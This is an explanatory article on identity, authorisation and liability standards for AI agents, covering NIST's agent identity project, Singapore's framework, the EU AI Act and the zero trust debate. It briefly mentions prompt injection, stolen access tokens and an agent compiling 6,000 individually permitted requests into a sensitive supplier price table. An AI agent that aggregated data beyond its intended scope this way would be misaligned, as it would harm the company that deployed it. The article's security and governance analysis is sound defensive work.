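NIST's February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposes to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. The candidates include OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth), SPIFFE, SCIM, MCP and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a graph and can update permissions in response to events. Booth and colleagues would also apply the zero trust standard and NIST's guidelines on digital identity and token protection. They plan to produce a practice guide based on commercially available products, much like NIST's earlier one for zero trust.

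The paper's questions for the public suggest that much remains unsettled. One is "How can zero-trust principles be applied to agent authorization?" Others are about how an agent could convey the intent of its actions and how a company can limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent combines, and who may see the result. A clerk at the manufacturer may be allowed to open any single contract, but a table of every supplier's prices would be far more valuable to a competitor. An agent could compile that table quickly, and each of its 6,000 requests would pass a check on access to individual contracts.

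The project focuses on agents inside organisations, where "greater control and visibility" are possible, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. That is a reasonable place to start, but a supplier's agent that negotiates with the manufacturer would be out of scope. A vendor's built-in agent is also hard to classify, because the customer has approved it but has little of that control and visibility.

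The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's (2026) conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026, the demonstration project was still "planned".

Meanwhile, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme in February to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. The programme imposes no requirements on vendors. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which are relevant to thefts like those at Drift and Context.ai. NIST also began a series of posts on agent identity in August and continued it in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

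Progress has been slower on "overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of systems. NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, moved the first drafts to between April and June 2026. It put agents in the last of five volumes, with the series due to finish in 2027.

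NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft after that outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST also renamed the project in that update because a September executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

These documents all build on earlier ones. The overlays reuse the SP 800-53 controls, and NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, follows the structure of its existing Cybersecurity Framework. NIST clearly prefers extension to replacement, but a company that wants official NIST controls for agents will probably have to wait until 2027.

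The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government didn't yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

### Singapore's advice and the EU's law

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary and, like the Five Eyes guidance, favours limiting an agent's tools and access. But it has no general rule that agents should do only low-risk work. Organisations choose suitable uses and decide which significant actions need a person's approval.

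The EU AI Act is binding, and companies that violate it can face large fines. Its main duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months, but SaaS customers often don't control those logs.

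The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what it is for, rather than how much access it has. An agent that only pays companies' invoices probably isn't high-risk, even if it can approve €50,000 at a time. The same software would probably be high-risk if the manufacturer used it to rank job applicants. Other EU laws may still apply, but the Act's deployer duties don't fill the gap in zero trust for the procurement agent.

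### Who answers for an agent's action?

| Text | Does it bind a private company? | Who answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Whoever the organisation's own policies name |
| NIST's concept paper and planned overlays | No, unless a contract or another rule requires them | They don't assign legal liability |
| Singapore's framework | No | The organisation and the people it makes responsible |
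| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company and the system fall within its scope | Providers and deployers, each for their own duties |

NIST says organisations can adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they want. US federal agencies have less freedom because they must apply the underlying SP 800-53 catalogue to their systems. A customer can make any of this advice binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract, though a small manufacturer may not have the bargaining power to do that with Microsoft or Google.

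The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies. An internal policy can make the head of purchasing responsible for the procurement agent. But if the agent pays €4,900 on a €4,180 contract, whether the manufacturer, the supplier or a software vendor bears the €720 loss depends on their contracts with one another and on general law rather than the policy. The agent can't pay damages, and Air Canada's failed attempt to deny responsibility for its chatbot suggests that companies are unlikely to escape liability by blaming their software.

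Industry groups want better evidence for such disputes. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions asked NIST for auditable records of delegation and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. Such records could show a court that Weber authorised €4,180 and not €4,900, but the court would still have to decide who pays.

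Responsibility is harder to establish when an agent acts on another company's site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent broke rules on how software identifies itself to Amazon's systems, according to the National Law Review. The case concerns roughly the kind of external agent that NIST's project leaves out.

### The best argument for each side

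The strongest official case for extending zero trust is in NIST's *Back to the Future*, the first post in the series on agent identity. Many agent deployments repeat old mistakes, such as sharing passwords, using keys that never expire and granting broad access. Organisations that couldn't fix these mistakes in their existing systems would probably repeat them in a new system.

Existing standards support short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and newer specifications extend those standards. Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify an action in detail, such as one payment of €4,180. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. That protection could have hindered the thieves who took Drift's tokens, unless they had taken the keys too.

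Of the Drift, Vercel, Replit and EchoLeak incidents, only EchoLeak counts against this argument.

One of the critics who commented on NIST's post wrote that identity management can't simply be "extended" to agents, because agents are probabilistic and permissions limit what agents can access but not what they do with it. That is true, but it is also true of employees, and a new identity system wouldn't change it.

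A commenter from Hushmesh, which is working on its own approach, made a better case for replacement. An agent's trustworthiness depends on the organisation that runs it, including its servers, administrators and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation has to trust all the others' arrangements. Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders steel from a supplier's agent, which books transport through a freight company's agent. A valid credential would identify the freight company's agent, but it wouldn't show whether somebody had stolen the key or tampered with the company's policy system.

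The risk also grows as the chain gets longer. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of a compromise in a year, a chain of ten has nearly a 10% chance of at least one compromise. The commenter wants a new architecture in which other organisations can cryptographically verify these dependencies.

This is a serious argument, and existing standards are weakest at this kind of work across organisations. But companies already depend on their suppliers' security, and they manage the risk with contracts, audits and limits on what each supplier can do. Cryptography would give the manufacturer better evidence, but it couldn't show that the freight company's administrators are honest, and the agent's authority would still need limits.

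### How much of the dispute is about words?

Okta calls for identity and access management "rebuilt for autonomy", but its proposal appears to extend zero trust rather than replace it. It wants systems that evaluate context continuously, track delegation across organisations and enforce policy in real time. NIST's zero trust standard already calls for dynamic policies and repeated checks, and Okta bases its approach on existing guidance from the OpenID Foundation and the security group OWASP. Okta sells identity products, so it has a reason to describe an extension as a rebuild.

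Okta also argues that asking people for consent can't work because agents perform 5,000 operations a minute, compared with 50 for a typical application. The figure seems high for one agent. If a model takes half a second to choose each action, it can choose 120 a minute, so 5,000 operations would require about 42 agents or many operations per action. But Okta's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, and NIST is also concerned about constant requests for approval.

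The term "zero trust" causes similar confusion because it can mean either products that check an employee's password and laptop or the principle of granting access on evidence instead of network location. Both sides want to go beyond the products but keep the principle. For example, the decentralised design by Huang, Narajala and colleagues would give agents a new kind of identity, yet the paper has "Zero-Trust" in its title.

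The OpenID Foundation's experts are between the two sides. South considers today's frameworks adequate for simple agents but not yet for highly autonomous ones. In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the detailed decisions people and agents expect identity systems to make and what organisations have implemented. Better implementation would narrow that gap without a new framework.

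The two sides still have a substantive disagreement about whether existing standards can support agents that work across many organisations. NIST's project won't provide much evidence on this while it excludes external agents. The two sides also disagree about whether identity and permissions are enough to justify approving an action. Another commenter on NIST's post, David Forbes, argues that a system should establish authority for each consequential action and refuse the action if it can't. A company could add this kind of runtime authorisation to zero trust.

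US agencies disagree about how soon organizations should adopt agents. NIST says it wants to speed up adoption by showing how standards can reduce the risk. CISA and the NSA signed guidance that advises keeping agents away from sensitive work for now. The manufacturer could follow every standard on NIST's list and still go against that guidance by letting its agent pay invoices.
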